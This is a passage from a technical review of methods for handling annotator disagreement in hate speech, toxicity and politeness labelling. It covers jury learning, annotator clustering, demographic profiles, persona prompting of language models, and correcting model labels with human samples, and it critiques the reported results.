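| Majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
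| One model, one output per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model has the best F1 and takes barely longer to train than the classifier trained on majority labels. It raises fewer false alarms but misses 40% of hateful posts, compared with 31% for the majority-label classifier. A platform that cares most about catching abuse might prefer the majority-label classifier, or lower the number of votes needed to flag a post.

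Using a separate output for each annotator brought no overall gain for six emotions from GoEmotions. The average F1 was 46.0 with majority labels and 45.2 with separate outputs. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, both averages were 45.3. Some annotators had never applied a particular emotion label in the training data, so their outputs for that emotion had no positive examples to train on.

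The predicted labels are more clearly useful for forecasting how much annotators will disagree. For hate speech and nearly all the emotions, the spread of these labels matched actual disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence did. On the Gab posts, the variance of the predictions averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority label was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong (the maximum possible is 0.25). A platform could therefore send high-variance posts to moderators.

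The method needs no information about annotators beyond anonymous identifiers, but it does need many labels from each person. This conflicts with comparing groups, for which researchers need many people with a few labels each.

### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the user decides whose predicted labels count. Gordon and colleagues built their system on the Kumar dataset, in which 17,280 people labelled 107,620 comments. Most people labelled only about 20, too few to train a separate model output for each person. The system therefore uses a technique from film recommendation, learning a numerical description of each annotator and of the groups that person belongs to. It combines these descriptions with the comment's text to predict that annotator's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

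A decision takes four steps:

1. The user assigns 12 seats, for example six to women and six to men.
2. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the seats.
3. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the twelve.
4. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median result. In Gordon and colleagues' test, a result of 1 or more counted as toxic.

Suppose the system predicts that women would give the "sweetheart" remark an average rating of 1.4 and men 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average rating from 12 jurors then has a standard deviation of about 0.29 from jury to jury.

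| Women on the jury | Men on the jury | Expected rating | Juries that find it toxic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.80 | 24% | Not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 0.95 | 43% | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | 1.025 | 53% | Toxic |

Replacing one man on the jury with a woman reverses the decision. The system can search for the smallest change that does this, and it also shows how many of the sampled juries disagreed with the result. Here, that count would show the user that the sampled juries split almost evenly, both with equal numbers of men and women and with seven women.

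The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average for comments outside its training data, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual annotator, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that group information does little to improve individual predictions. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

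Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's typical panel, and on average they changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The juries' composition may explain only part of that change, because the jury system is also a different and more accurate model. The researchers could have separated the two effects by comparing the moderators' juries with simulated juries that matched the dataset's mix of annotators.

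Whoever assigns the jury's seats decides whose views should count, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this person could exclude a relevant group or seat racists. They reply that a majority vote also gives some people more influence than others, but that nobody sees this choice because it depends on who signed up for the annotation work.

This is a good argument against treating a majority vote as neutral, but it doesn't show that a chosen jury is fairer. Nobody picked an arbitrary pool of annotators to get a particular result, whereas a platform could try different juries until one cleared a profitable user. Choosing a jury explicitly is better only if outsiders can see and challenge the choice. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the public try other juries. A platform should also fix the composition before it sees the jury's decisions.

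### Grouping annotators by how they label

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators using only their labels. They measure each pair's agreement on the texts both labelled, using Cohen's kappa or, where a text could have several labels, the overlap between the labels. A clustering algorithm then groups annotators who tend to agree, usually into three groups. Each group's label for a text is decided by majority vote within the group, and a classifier learns one output per group instead of one per annotator.

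The study covers 40 datasets for sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. In most of them, every annotator labelled every text, so there was nothing to cluster. In the 15 datasets where Belay and colleagues grouped annotators, a shared model with one output per group had an average F1 of 64.1, compared with 57.2 with one output per annotator and 52.7 with majority labels.

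Some of the 11-point gain over majority labels comes from comparison classifiers that had learned almost nothing. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 of 23.5. Always answering "negative" would score about the same, because 55% of the texts are negative and the F1 is averaged over the three labels. The scores for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match those of a constant answer. Without these three datasets, the gain falls to 6 points.

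The English hate speech data are the Gab posts used in *Dealing with Disagreements*. In that study, an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 of 57.3 for hateful posts, which implies an average F1 of about 76 over both labels. Belay and colleagues' best result with groups was 73.6, although they used a different language model.

They also scored every method by how well it predicted the majority label, so the results don't show whether groups preserve minority views. The final vote also has a hidden weighting. If eleven annotators form groups of two, two and seven, and each group has one vote, four people can outvote seven. This weighting might be desirable, but choosing it is as much a value judgement as choosing a jury. A group whose members agree may also be careless workers who all click the same answer.

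### Learning from demographic profiles

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* uses annotators' traits, including education, politics, age, gender and race, to predict how each person will label a text. The classifier converts each person's full profile into a list of numbers, which it combines with the text to make the prediction. Training moves two people's numbers closer together when they give the same text the same label and further apart when they disagree.

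The researchers tested it on the Measuring Hate Speech and Kumar datasets, with three ways of turning text into numbers. The table compares it with a classifier trained on majority labels. All scores are F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' labels.

| Text encoder | Hate speech, majority labels | Hate speech, profiles | Toxicity, majority labels | Toxicity, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
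| Sentence-BERT | 41.5 | 72.5 | 48.6 | 64.5 |
| BERT | 69.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 70.2 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 64.5 |

The paper's main results are in the first row, where profiles appear to add 31 points for hate speech. With the other two encoders, profiles add about 1 point for hate speech and 3 or 4 for toxicity.

The paper also disputes the conclusion of *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, in which Orlikowski and colleagues found that grouping annotators by one trait worked no better than grouping them at random. It attributes its better results to using many traits together. But a combination of eight or so traits may fit only one or two people, and nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test data also appear in the training data, so the classifier may have learned how individual annotators label. Testing it on annotators whose labels were not in the training data, or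 shuffling the profiles between annotators, would show whether the traits matter.

### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

Language models can label text far more cheaply than people, but they match some annotators' labels better than others'. Earlier studies found larger gaps between model and human labels for Black annotators and, on offensiveness, for older annotators. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) found in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* that GPT-5.2's estimates for both politeness and offensiveness were furthest off for annotators aged 50 and over.

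The samples from POPQUORN contained 1,000 ratings per task, but only about 110 of the offensiveness ratings and 50 of the politeness ratings came from people over 50. Samples of this size can misrepresent differences between groups. In the offensiveness sample, men's ratings averaged 0.19 points higher than women's, although the gap in the full dataset is close to zero.

The obvious remedy is persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old woman. Mehrotra and colleagues compared this with a plain prompt and with one that included a few human-labelled texts. The table shows the models' average error, in percentage points, in estimating how offensive different demographic groups find the texts.

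| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 64.3 | 21.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 34.1 |

Personas, which describe a person to the model, increased the error for six of the eight models. For politeness, they reduced the error for four models and increased it for the other four. A few real judgments, given as labelled examples, produced the lowest error on offensiveness for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have since come out and may respond to personas differently.

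### Combining model labels with human ones

Mehrotra and colleagues propose using a model's labels for everything and a limited number of human labels to correct them. Their method, perspective-driven inference, estimates how each group rates a collection of texts on average. It has six steps:

1. The language model labels every text.
2. People label a random sample. In the main test, this used 100 of the 200 human labels in the budget.
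3. A second, simpler model learns to predict the language model's error from the annotator's traits, such as age and gender.
4. The researchers spend the rest of the budget in three batches, giving groups with larger predicted errors a higher chance of selection. After each batch, they update the predictions.
5. They weight each human label by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that groups sampled more heavily don't distort the result, and use these labels to correct the model's average for each group.
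6. They repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

The correction in the fifth step is

$$\hat\theta_g = \bar H_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar M_{\text{rest}} - \bar M_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where $\bar H$ is the weighted average of the human labels in group $g$, $\bar M$ the weighted average of the model's labels, and $\lambda$ a number that sets how far to rely on the model. Suppose people over 50 call 30% of their sampled texts offensive. The model says 50% for the same texts and 45% for the rest. It is much too strict, but it also indicates that the sampled texts were somewhat worse than the others. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate for the over-50s is 30 + (45 − 50) = 25%.

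The next table shows the average error for offensiveness, in percentage points, with GPT-5.2 as the model. "Random sampling" applies the same kind of correction but chooses all 200 human labels at random.

| Method | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with labelled examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Correction, random sampling | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Correction, targeted sampling | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

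Nearly all the improvement comes from having human labels at all. Targeting reduced the error for the over-50s by 0.4 points and increased it by almost 5 points for the youngest group. For politeness, targeting cut the over-50s' error more, from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error across all groups again rose.

Mehrotra and colleagues didn't compare the method with using the 200 human labels alone. If about 32% of offensiveness ratings and 44% of politeness ratings are positive, as in their data, a random sample of 200 labels would give an error of roughly 7 points for offensiveness and 12 for politeness for the over-50s. With random sampling, GPT-5.2's labels therefore seem to have helped a little on offensiveness and not at all on politeness.

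Targeting can help only if the model's error differs between groups. The researchers found no significant differences on three other datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and they recommend checking for such differences in the initial random sample. The method also produces group averages rather than corrected labels for individual texts, so it suits researchers comparing how groups react better than platforms making decisions about individual posts. It also requires more labelling from the groups whose reactions models predict least accurately.

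### When the dataset has no demographics

Several of these remedies work without annotators' age or gender, but all of them need more than the majority label.

| Remedy | What it needs | Works without demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised pool | New annotators from the group | No, but recruiters can ask |
| Soft labels | Vote counts | Yes |
| One output per annotator | Anonymous identifiers, many labels per person | Yes |
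| Grouping by agreement | Anonymous identifiers, texts in common | Yes |
| Jury with seats for groups | Identifiers and traits | No |
| Learned profiles | Traits linked to labels | No |
| Persona prompting | A prompt | Yes, but nobody can check the result |
| Model labels corrected by group | New human labels with traits | No |

Civil Comments includes anonymous annotator identifiers, so a developer could use soft labels or try grouping annotators by how often they agree with each other. A separate output for each of the more than 8,000 annotators would be impractical.

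The Kaggle version of the Wikipedia comments has only majority labels, so a developer who wants each annotator's label would need to collect new ones or use Jigsaw's original release. Even having every annotator's label wouldn't correct a bias that comes from the texts, such as the link between "old" and sad emoticons, which Díaz and colleagues reduced by removing tweets from the training data.
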